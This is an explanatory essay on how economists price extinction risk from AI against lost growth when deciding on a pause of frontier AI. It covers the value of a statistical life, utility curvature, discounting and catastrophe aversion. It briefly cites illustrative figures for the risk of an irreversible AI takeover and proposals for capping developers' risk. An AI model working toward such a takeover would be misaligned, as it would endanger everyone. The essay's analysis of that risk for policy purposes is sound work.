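# Pricing extinction risk against growth: the value of a statistical life and discounting in decisions to pause frontier AI

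## The decision and the economic tools applied to it

Advanced artificial intelligence may speed up economic growth and lead to cures for diseases that now kill millions of people. Many of the researchers who build it also warn that it could kill everyone. Some economists treat the choice between pressing ahead and holding back as a problem of pricing risk, and they use much the same tools that governments apply to road safety or air pollution. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks under what conditions society should continue the rapid progress of AI and when it should stop.

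A pause here means a deliberate halt or delay in training or deploying more capable frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day), either for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. It delays growth and medical progress, so some people die who would otherwise have lived. It may also lower the chance of extinction, if researchers use the time well. Jones points out that the world in which AI transforms living standards is also the one in which it seems most likely to be dangerous, so assuming a weaker AI tends to reduce both the losses from a pause and the case for one.

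In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* laid out four options for American regulators: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, a rule that companies automate their research only with older models, and a cap on the risk each company may run, for example 1% a month. In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that an extra year or two of work on aligning AI with human intentions could greatly reduce the danger, though he did not want training to halt. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he discussed legislation further but still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable." The same day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable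 superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, but the proposal does not specify where to set the first one, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which it said came "at a real competitive cost." *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. These companies fear losing a lead over rivals. An economist would leave most of that loss out of the cost to society, since a customer who buys from a rival still gets the service. The social cost of a delay is that everyone gets better services, or cures, later.

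That leaves two quantities in different units. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that does safety research first and then resumes development. In one scenario, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services under this policy, and the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Gan reports the two figures separately, without converting one into the other. When the risk falls that much, perhaps no conversion is needed. But if the same 13% loss reduced the risk only from 5% to 4%, we couldn't judge the policy without saying how much AI service a percentage point of survival is worth.

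### Expected utility

Economists put outcomes in a common unit by giving each one a utility, a number for how good it is. They multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results to get a choice's expected utility. They recommend the choice with the highest expected utility.

For a pause, let U be the total welfare of a future in which the AI arrives now and does not kill everyone. Let K be the welfare lost when it arrives later. Write δ₀ for the extinction risk of launching now and δ₁ for the risk of launching after the pause, and set the welfare of an extinct world at zero. Then the two expected utilities are

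launch now: (1 − δ₀) × U

pause first: (1 − δ₁) × (U − K)

and they are equal when

δ₀ − δ₁ = (1 − δ₁) × K/U.

The left side is the break-even risk cut, the smallest fall in extinction risk that would justify a pause. Suppose that U is 100, that the delay reduces it by 1, and that launching now carries a 10% risk of extinction. Launching now has an expected utility of 90. Pausing has an expected utility of 99 × (1 − δ₁), where δ₁ is the extinction risk after the pause. This exceeds 90 if δ₁ is below about 9.1%, so the pause has to cut the risk by about 0.9 percentage points.

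This leaves out a lot, such as a rival who keeps working through the pause, but it shows the difficulty in estimating K/U, which is a ratio of two amounts of welfare and can't be calculated from lost output alone. Converting output to welfare requires knowing how much extra consumption is worth to people who may already be rich, and how much it is worth compared with being alive.

### Diminishing marginal utility and the CRRA function

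An extra $1,000 a year matters more to someone living on $10,000 than to someone living on $100,000. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. The models of AI risk mostly express it with one function, in which c is a person's consumption:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

The formula is undefined when γ equals 1, so ū + log c replaces it. The parameter γ is the curvature of utility. The value of one more dollar is proportional to c^(−γ), so doubling a person's consumption cuts that value to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3.

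The function is called constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA, because a person with this utility feels the same way about a gamble over a given percentage of consumption whether rich or poor. Take a coin flip that either halves or doubles a person's consumption. With γ = 1, the person is indifferent to it. With γ = 2, the person would accept a sure loss of up to 20% of consumption to avoid it. In these models, γ measures both how much people dislike gambles and how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. Both matter to a society deciding whether to risk its survival for faster growth.

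In most of economics, the constant ū has no effect. A household choosing how much to save compares one level of consumption with another, and adding the same number to the utility of both doesn't change the choice. The constant matters a great deal once death is a possible outcome. Economists can assign any number to the utility of being dead, and they choose zero. But with γ = 2 and no constant, utility is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. Every life would then count as worse than death, and a planner who followed the formula would prefer extinction. Adding a large enough ū corrects this by making utility positive at ordinary levels of consumption.

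How large it should be is an empirical matter, and the evidence comes from what people give up for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with some 40 years left, which makes about $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person is around $40,000. A year of life is then worth about six times a year's consumption, and Jones writes this ratio as

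v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c),

where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption and turns welfare into money. Now measure consumption so that today's American average is 1. With γ = 2, u′(1) is 1 and v(1) is just ū − 1. For that to equal 6, ū must be 7.

With these numbers, an average American year has a utility of 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, and multiplying consumption by ten raises it to 6.9. Utility cannot exceed 7 at any level of consumption, because the constant ū is an upper limit whenever γ is above 1. Unlimited growth could therefore add at most 1, while extinction would remove all 6. With γ = 1 there is no upper limit, so growth can add far more.

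### Discounting and hazard rates

The analysis so far assumes that all costs and benefits arrive at once. The costs of a real pause fall in the next few years, while much of what it protects lies decades or centuries ahead, so its value depends on the weight given to future welfare. Economists usually set this weight with a pure rate of time preference, ρ, which gives welfare t years from now a weight of e^(−ρt). At 1% a year, welfare 40 years ahead counts for 67% of the same welfare today, and welfare a century ahead for 37%. A constant stream of welfare that lasts forever is worth one year's welfare divided by ρ, which is 100 years' worth at a rate of 1% and 50 at 2%.

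This puts a bound on K/U. If a one-year pause simply moves the whole AI future back by a year, then at a rate of 1% that future loses about 1% of its present value. The net loss is smaller still, because people go on living, and mostly enjoying it, during the pause. At 2% the bound doubles. A planner who discounts heavily thus finds a pause more expensive relative to the future it protects. (Governments usually discount money instead of welfare, at a higher rate that allows for people growing richer, a complication that matters a lot when AI makes growth explosive.)

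A hazard rate describes risk that persists over time. It is the chance, per month or per year, that a disaster happens now, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard δ, the probability of surviving T years is e^(−δT). A hazard of 1% a year for 40 years leaves a 67% chance of survival and a 33% chance of disaster. Adding the yearly rates would give 40%, which is too high because a world that ends in year ten faces no risk in year eleven. The correction is slight over short periods. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month comes to about 11% over a year, compared with 12% from adding the monthly rates.

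Small hazards pile up quickly all the same. The AI Futures Project's example of a cap supposes three leading companies, each running a risk of about 1% a month. Together that is 3% a month, and it reaches 40% in about seventeen months. Forty percent is in fact the project's own illustrative figure for the risk that would remain under such a regime, down from 75% at full speed. (The disaster it has in mind is an irreversible AI takeover, which might or might not kill everyone.)

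Discounting at 1% a year reduces the weight on welfare 40 years ahead to 67%, as does a 1% yearly hazard, and applying both reduces it to 45%. Discounting lowers the weight because the planner has decided that later welfare should count for less, whereas a hazard lowers it because there may be nobody left to enjoy that welfare.

Jones's simplest model puts most of these pieces into one line. N people run an AI for T years. While it runs, their consumption grows at rate g from a starting level c₀, and they face a hazard δ. All the growth and all the danger arrive immediately, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. Expected utility is

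e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The first factor is the chance of survival, and the last is a survivor's yearly utility. The middle factor scales that utility from one person in one year to the whole population over an infinite future. It multiplies the rest of the expression and doesn't change which T is best, so in this model neither the discount rate nor the population size affects how long society should run the AI. Both matter when costs and benefits fall in different years or on different people, as they do with a pause.

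### What goes in from outside, and what decides the price

None of this establishes how dangerous AI is. Jones tries yearly hazards of 1% and 2% and calls them "completely made up." *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an account of the work from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports his caution that the results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. The AI Futures Project offers its 75% and 40% only as examples. Economists can work out whether a pause is worth making from the risk before it, the risk after it and the growth forgone, but they have to get all three figures from elsewhere.

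Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with some fixed probability of disaster, because the odds depend on how carefully people build the AI. He is right about the odds, and this is a fair objection to anyone who gives only a single number for the risk. It is a much weaker objection to pricing a pause, which requires two numbers, δ₀ and δ₁, and makes sense only if what people do during the pause can make them differ.

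Given the risks and the lost growth, four inputs determine whether a pause is worthwhile. One is the price of mortality risk, which fixes ū and therefore how much being alive is worth compared with being richer. Another is γ, which determines how much growth can raise welfare. A third is the discount rate, which sets how much the years after the pause count relative to the years during it.

The fourth input is who is counted, which can change how the problem is described. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal." Everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance, so waiting is dangerous for them too. Suppose that 1% of them die each year and that ρ is also 1%. A planner who counts only these people discounts their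 future by 2% a year. If births replace the dead and the planner also counts the newcomers, the rate is 1%, which halves the maximum loss from a year's delay, measured as a share of the future at stake.

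## What people pay to avoid small risks of death

Some buyers pay extra for a safer car, and some workers accept a more dangerous job because it pays better. Economists use choices like these to estimate how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life (VSL) in this group is $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in their risk gives the same figure, $1,000 ÷ 0.0001.

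The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. Few people could pay $10 million to escape certain death or would accept that sum to die. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, gives the example of 100,000 people who each pay $100 for a small reduction in risk, or $10 million in total. It notes that its rules typically cut a person's yearly risk by 1 in 1,000 at most. Whether the same rate applies to a large risk that everyone shares is a separate question. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising projects, has a similar measure, the value of a prevented fatality, which officials are not supposed to use in emergencies or rescues.

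Thomas Schelling argued in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968) that the value of safety depends on what it is worth to the people at risk. The older method counted only the earnings lost when someone died, so it gave almost no value to the life of a retired person.

The price also follows from a utility function. Take someone who will consume c this year, and who faces a small probability p of dying before enjoying any of it. With the utility of death set at zero, expected utility is (1 − p) × u(c). A cut of Δp in the risk adds Δp × u(c), while giving up a dollar costs about u′(c). The most this person would pay is therefore about Δp × u(c)/u′(c), and dividing by Δp gives

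VSL for one year = u(c)/u′(c).

Dividing again by c gives Jones's ratio v(c). For a whole remaining life, the discounted sum of future utility replaces u(c).

Jones builds on four earlier works in this tradition. Sherwin Rosen worked out the value of changes in life expectancy in 1988. In 2003, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel, and separately William Nordhaus, applied the theory to the gains from longer lives in the United States. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), by Robert Hall and Jones, asked how much a country should spend on health care as it gets richer. In their model, extra consumption within a year quickly loses value, but extra years of life do not. People therefore spend a growing share of their income on staying alive as they get richer, and Hall and Jones projected that the best share for the United States would probably exceed 30% by mid-century. The models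 of AI risk use the same reasoning to compare growth with survival.

### Wages and surveys

Most estimates come from wages. Researchers match workers' pay with the death rates in their occupations and industries, and use a regression to control for education, experience and other influences on pay. If otherwise similar workers earn $1,000 a year more for an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death, their VSL is $10 million. W. Kip Viscusi's *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life* describes labor-market estimates as the main basis for valuing mortality risks in a broad range of regulations.

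Workers choose their jobs, however, and those who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous ones. They may accept a smaller premium than other people would demand, which makes the estimate too low for the population as a whole. Very productive workers can also get both high pay and safe conditions, which hides part of the premium. On the other hand, dangerous jobs are often dirty or exhausting too, and some of the extra pay compensates for that, which pushes the estimate up. The method also assumes that workers know the risks.

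Publication bias is another problem. Theory predicts that riskier work pays more, so a researcher who finds the opposite may suspect the data and leave the result out, which makes the published average too high. Viscusi found that choosing the "best" estimate from each study makes this bias worse. But Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, a paper led by the World Health Organization, report that bias-corrected estimates for the United States are broadly consistent with the figures US agencies use. Publication bias therefore casts more doubt on individual studies than on the usual American range.

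Researchers can instead ask people what they would pay for a given cut in risk. These stated-preference surveys can cover retired people and deaths from illness, which wage data mostly miss. Their best-known fault is that the answers vary too little with the size of the risk. Suppose people offer $500 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk and $600 to remove one twice as large. The first answer implies a VSL of $5 million and the second implies $3 million, so the result depends on which question the researcher asked. HM Treasury warns that survey responses are often biased or inconsistent, and allows the method only where robust evidence from actual behavior is lacking. Even so, Britain relies on surveys for its official value of a year in good health.

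### Official values and recent changes

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists a VSL of $14.2 million for 2025, on a page updated in March 2026. The department has raised the figure from $9.1 million in 2012, in line with prices and real incomes. The Department of Health and Human Services used $13.4 million for 2024, according to Pega and colleagues. The EPA still recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which is almost $12 million in 2025 dollars when adjusted only for inflation. Jones's $10 million is a little low by current American standards.

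In 1984 EPA drew its value of a statistical life from six wage studies with a central estimate of $4.6 million in 2001 dollars. Its present figure comes from 26 studies, 21 based on wages and five on surveys, and the newest are more than thirty years old. In its guidelines for economic analysis, EPA (2024) conceded that the data are dated and "may rely on obsolete preferences for risk and income."

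British values are lower. The Treasury minister Lord Livermore gave £70,000, in 2020–21 prices, as the value of a quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how good it is, in a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025). NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England should fund, generally uses only £20,000 to £30,000, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025). *Resource allocation in public sector programmes* compares the values used by health departments with those used by transport and environment departments in several countries, and the health value was far lower in 13 of 15 comparisons. This is partly because a health service with a fixed budget has to consider what else the money could buy, which may be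 quite different from what patients would pay.

In January 2026, EPA (2026) announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, although the main American VSL figures stayed in place. In the announcement, which was part of its analysis of a rule on combustion turbines, the agency argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision." It listed uncertainties ranging from the effects of low concentrations to the valuation of deaths. It will still report emissions in tons. For the turbine rule, it estimates net savings to operators of $34 million to $87 million at a 3% discount rate and gives no dollar figure for health effects.

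Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* objected that the agency was attacking peer-reviewed methods it had used for decades. An EPA spokesperson replied to such criticism in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering." EPA also said it would resume monetizing benefits once its models meet "rigorous" standards. It has a point about false precision, but an official who compares a dollar cost with a blank can easily treat the blank as zero. HM Treasury requires a value for fatality risk for that reason. The same danger arises in deciding whether to pause frontier AI, where the lost output is given in dollars without a dollar value for the lower chance of extinction.

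### From a statistical life to years of consumption

Jones spread $10 million evenly over 40 remaining years of life to get a v(c) of about six. At that value, a person would give up about 0.6% of a year's consumption to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing the year.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values the whole remaining life of a 40-year-old at $10 million. That equals about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year, the American average in 2023. Avoiding a 0.1% chance of immediate death is then worth $10,000, or 18% of one year's consumption. When the danger lies ten years ahead, he counts only the 30 years of life that would remain and discounts them at 1% a year, which reduces the value from 180 years of consumption to about 120.

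These two conversions don't quite agree. Spread over 40 years, 180 is 4.5 a year, not six, because Jones raised consumption from $40,000 to $56,000 but kept the VSL the same. Dividing the Department of Transportation's 2023 figure of $13.2 million by $56,000 gives about 236 for the whole life, or 5.9 for each year, so six is still reasonable for the United States, but 180 looks low.

Dividing by 40 also assumes that people value a year four decades away as much as this one. If they discount future welfare at 1% a year, 40 years count as about 33, and the same $10 million implies a v(c) of about 7.6 when consumption is $40,000. At 3% they count as about 23 years, and v(c) is 10.7. The British figures give a lower v(c) of about 3.5, based on a life-year worth £70,000 and household consumption of roughly £20,000 a head in 2020–21. A lower v(c) raises the risk to life that a model treats as acceptable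 in exchange for growth, so the choice of country and method affects the result even before anyone has estimated the danger from AI.

### Age

If a year of life is worth $250,000 at every age, the VSL is $15 million for a 20-year-old with 60 years left and $3.75 million for a 70-year-old with 15 years left. The amount people pay to reduce their risk of death may fall less steeply with age, since older people often have more savings and less reason to keep them.

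Agencies mostly avoid this problem by using one VSL for everybody. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, the White House told agencies not to vary the VSL by age, but to use larger life-year values for senior citizens. EPA's 2003 analysis of the Clear Skies plan on air pollution caused an outcry by trying a "senior discount" for people over 65. In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance to test its results with a VSL of $26 million for children, twice the adult figure. It withdrew that guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission objected that the evidence came from four surveys of unrepresentative groups, such as parents in Milan and Orlando, and that a person's VSL would suddenly halve at 18.

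The people who die because a pause delays a cure are mostly old, whereas extinction kills people of every age. Counting life-years instead of lives therefore tends to favor a pause, unless the cures would have given old people decades more life.

### Income and the rest of the world

Richer people pay more to avoid a given risk. Economists measure how much more with the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. The U.S. Department of Transportation adopted an elasticity of 0.55 in its 2008 guidance (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2011). After a new review of the research in 2013, the department raised it to 1.0 in its *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, which makes the VSL rise in proportion to income.

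The utility function from the AI models implies an elasticity of its own. Differentiating u(c)/u′(c) gives

income elasticity of the VSL = γ + 1/v(c),

if consumption rises in proportion to income. With v(c) at six, the elasticity is about 1.17 when γ is 1, and about 2.17 when γ is 2. An elasticity of 1.0 would require a γ of about 0.83, and utility would then have no upper limit. This is awkward for Jones's cautious results, which depend on a γ of 2 or more. It isn't decisive, because comparisons between people at one time may be a poor guide to what happens when a whole society gets richer. But the official elasticity and a γ of 2 cannot both be right within this model.

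The difference is large for poor people. With γ = 2 and Jones's other numbers, v(c) is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to the American average. Someone who consumes half the average has a v(c) of 2.5 and about a fifth of the average VSL, compared with half under an elasticity of 1.0. Below about $11,400 of yearly consumption, v(c) falls under one. Jones repeats Rosen's argument that it shouldn't, because a person would surely give up a year's consumption in order to have that year's consumption. Below about $5,700, the formula implies that life is worse than death. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly don't think so, which means a function fitted to the average American can't be extended to them unchanged.

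Pega and colleagues use a simpler method. They multiply the American VSL by a country's income relative to the United States, raised to the power of the elasticity:

VSL in a country = $13.4 million × (its income per person / $85,980)^elasticity.

They set the elasticity at 1.0 for every country, which makes a statistical life worth 156 years of income everywhere. The global average is 3.76 million international dollars (a unit that adjusts for price differences between countries), and they project 9.77 million by 2100 under a middling path of economic growth. They warn that the right elasticity becomes more uncertain as incomes fall, because most of the evidence comes from richer countries. For a country with an income of $10,000 per person, the VSL would be $4.1 million at an elasticity of 0.55, about $1.6 million at 1.0, and about $0.5 million at 1.5.

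A pause in frontier AI would affect people in all these countries. Applying the American VSL to everyone would value removing a 1-in-10,000 risk at about $1,340 per person, whereas the global average implies about $376. Adding up local values instead would make a death in a country with an income of $10,000 count for less than an eighth of an American one. Pega and colleagues insist that analysts also report who gains and who pays. A planner who adds up utilities avoids some of this disparity, since a dollar is worth more to a poor person, but still has to decide how that person would trade income against survival.

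If the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life is exactly 1.0, the American ratio of 156 years of income applies worldwide, although the dollar figure does not. If the elasticity is higher, poorer people would give up a smaller share of their income for the same safety, and the American ratio would overstate what most of the world would sacrifice for a pause.

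## Does the price hold when the risk is large and everyone shares it?

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is estimated mainly from choices about very small risks. Estimates of the risk from AI are often much larger than those. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Extinction would also kill everyone at once, whereas accidents at work mostly kill people one at a time. Either difference could make the usual VSL the wrong price for extinction risk.

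### Paying to remove a large risk

Jones values a person's remaining life at 180 years of consumption. Multiplying that by a 1% risk puts the price of removing the risk at 1.8 years of consumption, or about $100,000. This is more than a year's GDP per person, and nobody can give up 180% of what they consume in a year. The multiplication fails because it treats every dollar given up as worth the same as the first. With γ = 2, once someone has given up half their consumption, the next dollar is worth four times as much to them as the first was.

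Comparing utilities gives the right answer. Set a year's consumption at 1, and let x be the share of it that a person gives up. With γ = 2, this costs 1/(1 − x) − 1 in utility. Removing the risk is worth 1% of 180, so the most the person would pay solves

1/(1 − x) − 1 = 1.8

and x is 64%. (It would be 83% with γ = 1 and 53% with γ = 3.) If the person pays in equal parts over ten years and does not discount, each payment can cost 0.18 in utility, and x is about 15% a year. That comes to 1.5 years of consumption, more than twice the total the person would pay in a single year. A pause that makes everyone slightly poorer for a decade is therefore much easier to bear than one that costs the same amount all at once.

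Jones runs into this problem when he estimates how much society should spend each year to reduce the risk. A linear shortcut gives 40% of GDP, but he notes that the shortcut isn't valid for a sum that large. His exact answer is less than half as much.

The gap is widest when death is certain. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) cites estimates by Julien Hugonnier and colleagues, based on what about 8,000 people spent on health care and insurance. They estimate a VSL of about $8.4 million, but that a person would pay at most $447,000 to escape certain death. Adding up VSLs across a country also gives a total larger than its people could pay. At $10 million each, the total for all Americans is about three times what the country would produce in 40 years at today's GDP per person.

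A high starting risk, however, raises the price. People who will probably die anyway have less reason to keep their money, so they would pay more for a small improvement in their chances, which economists call the dead-anyway effect. If people pay with money they could enjoy only by surviving, cutting the risk from 50% to 49% is worth about twice as much to them as cutting it from 1% to zero.

### The price of accepting a risk

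Now suppose the same person has to accept a new risk in exchange for money. With γ = 2, extra consumption of a raises a year's utility by 1 − 1/(1 + a), which stays below 1 however large a is. The table compares the two prices for someone who pays or receives money over ten years and then faces the danger, with a remaining life still worth 180. All amounts are shares of normal yearly consumption.

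| Risk of death | Linear rule | Most the person would pay to remove it | Least the person would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 18% | 15% | 22% |
| 5% | 90% | 47% | 900% |
| 10% | 180% | 64% | No amount is enough |

For tiny risks, the amount a person would pay to remove the risk is about the same as the amount they would want for taking it on, which is why a government can use one VSL for road safety. At 5%, the person would pay about half their consumption to remove the risk but would want ten times their normal consumption to take it on. Above about 5.6%, no sum is enough, because ten years of unlimited wealth add at most 10 to utility and the risk takes away more than that.

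Wealth that lasts a lifetime can compensate for a larger risk. With ū = 7, it can raise yearly utility from 6 to almost 7, which would make up for a risk of up to one in seven, or 14%. Jones gets a smaller maximum, 7.1%, in a model where consumption would grow by 2% a year even without AI, which leaves AI less to add. With γ = 3, the maximum is 2.6%.

The choice between the two prices depends on who has the right to decide. If people have a right not to face the danger, anyone who wants to launch a risky AI owes them the amount in the last column. If developers have a right to launch, the public has to buy a pause and can offer only what it can afford. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks whether faster growth would be enough compensation for a given risk, while in his later paper on spending he asks how much people would pay to reduce it. An estimate from one paper can't simply be used to answer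 the other's question. A planner who knows what a pause would cost and how much risk it would remove can avoid the choice by comparing expected utilities.

### When everyone dies together

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. He acknowledges that many people instinctively see the two as different, and that acting on this instinct could mean accepting less risk from AI.

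Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call this instinct catastrophe aversion. Given two policies with the same expected number of deaths, a catastrophe-averse planner chooses the one where the number varies less. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of two people lives or dies. Under policy A, both live if the coin lands heads and both die if it lands tails. Under policy B, exactly one dies, and the coin decides which. Under either policy, each person has an even chance of dying and the expected number of deaths is one. A catastrophe-averse planner prefers B because one person always survives.

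Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is neutral between the two because it multiplies expected deaths by the VSL. There is a good argument for this. If both people care only about their own survival, neither has any reason to prefer B, and it's hard to see on whose behalf the planner would pay for it. Shulman and Thornley use this neutral method in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley assume that such a disaster would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, so an average American's risk of dying in one is about 1% per decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

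Others would choose policy A. Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and have four aircraft available, one of which is defective, though they don't know which. He thought they should all take the same plane, because each has the same chance of survival either way and flying together nearly removes the chance that some of them will have to mourn the others. Marc Fleurbaey, an economist who works on fairness, has a similar preference because he dislikes inequality. His method replaces each outcome with the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages those levels over the outcomes. A world in which one person lives and the other dies scores badly because it is so unequal, so policy A scores higher. Applied to AI, this reasoning would favor a 10% chance of extinction over the certain death of 10% of humanity, and I don't expect many people to agree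 with that.

Bommier and Zuber proposed a formula that can support policy B. It multiplies terms for different people instead of adding their utilities, so each additional survivor counts for less than the one before, and losing the last survivors is especially bad. In one version, a world with two survivors scores 1.5, a world with one scores 1, and an empty world scores zero. Policy A then averages 0.75 and policy B scores 1. *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2014) applied a multiplicative approach to climate change, and in its illustration the approach affected policy about as much as multiplying the hazard rate by 100.

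Catastrophe aversion conflicts with fairness, as Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Suppose one person is certain to die and another is certain to live. Giving each of them an independent 50% risk is fairer, but it creates a one-in-four chance that both die. Another drawback of Bommier and Zuber's formula is that the value of saving one person depends on how many others are alive, even if the policy doesn't affect them.

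Most surveys don't find catastrophe aversion. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show the opposite and only three support it. In one study, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground with the same number in separate accidents. Two-thirds thought the separate accidents were worse, and a fifth thought the single accident was. But most of the surveys involved fewer than 1,000 potential deaths, and the answers can depend on the wording. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 people. When they described the options in terms of deaths, 78% chose to gamble on saving everyone. When they described the same options in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the one with a certain outcome. One of the three results in favor of catastrophe aversion concerned nuclear accidents, which are rare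 and outside people's control. AI disasters are probably more like nuclear accidents than train crashes, so the surveys are weak evidence that people would consider extinction only as bad as the same number of separate deaths.

The two-person example also leaves out people not yet born. Extinction would prevent all future lives, while the death of 10% of the population would not, and that may be the best reason to treat the two outcomes differently.

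### The dismal theorem

A catastrophe is even harder to price when nobody knows how bad it could be. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers a society that must estimate how variable its future consumption is from limited data. It can't rule out extreme outcomes, so its estimates have a fat tail, meaning the probability of a collapse falls only slowly as the collapse gets worse. The value of an extra dollar also rises very quickly as consumption approaches zero. Averaged over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, that value is infinite. The society would then give up almost anything today to be sure of having a little more in the future.

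To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people die. He links it to the value of survival, λ, measured in years of consumption. With γ = 2 and present consumption at 1,

D = 1/(1 + λ).

An ordinary VSL of about 100 years of consumption makes D about 1% of present consumption. Weitzman wants λ to represent something closer to the value of civilization, which is presumably much higher. If λ is 1,000, D is about 0.1%. His dismal theorem says that the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ increases, no matter how many observations society has. The price of preventing a catastrophe can therefore depend mainly on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

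Rheinberger and Treich note that William Nordhaus and other critics focused on the limitations of the CRRA utility function. With γ above 1 and no lower limit, utility falls toward minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, so even the tiniest chance of total ruin outweighs everything else. A lower limit on utility removes the infinity. Weitzman had already conceded this, but argued that the answer would still depend heavily on where economists put the limit. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities.

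His argument is the stronger one for AI. Jones's models give extinction a utility of zero, so the loss and the price are both finite. But the price still depends on the value of survival. People would pay at most 15% of their consumption over ten years to remove a 1% risk if survival is worth 180 years of consumption per person, and at most 50% if it is worth 1,000 years. In 2004 Richard Posner, an American judge, used a VSL of $28 million to reflect the horror of extinction, though wage data can't show whether that figure is too high or too low. Multiplied by a future population of 12 billion, it put the benefit of preventing extinction at $336 quadrillion.

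### Several catastrophes at once

AI is one of several dangers that a government might pay to reduce, and the value of each large project depends on the others. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example with two disasters, each of which will halve future consumption unless society prevents it. With γ = 2 and no discounting, society would give up 33% of its present and future consumption to prevent one disaster if it were the only threat. If both threaten, the amount it would give up to prevent one rises to 40%, because the other would make people poorer and each remaining dollar more valuable. Yet society would give up only 60% to prevent both, less than the 80% found by adding the two amounts.

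Suppose preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since 35% is less than 40%. But after paying for one, society would give up only 33% of what it has left to prevent the other, so it should stop there. Dealing with the worst disaster first can also be a mistake. In another of their examples, with three disasters, the best policy is to prevent the two lesser ones and leave the worst.

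Martin and Pindyck (2020) extend the method to disasters that kill people. With a VSL of seven times lifetime consumption and γ = 2, a pandemic that killed 5% of the population would be as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption. They find that society would permanently give up more than 10% of its consumption to prevent major pandemics, partly because of the background risk of economic disasters. They defend using the VSL on the grounds that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying, but this defense is much weaker for a 10% risk of extinction.

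Other threats to human survival affect the price differently from economic disasters. If a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might kill everyone later, preventing extinction by AI saves fewer expected years of life, and people should pay less for it. Jones suggests including such threats in the discount factor and expects them to make little difference if they are small.

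## How utility curvature decides between growth and survival

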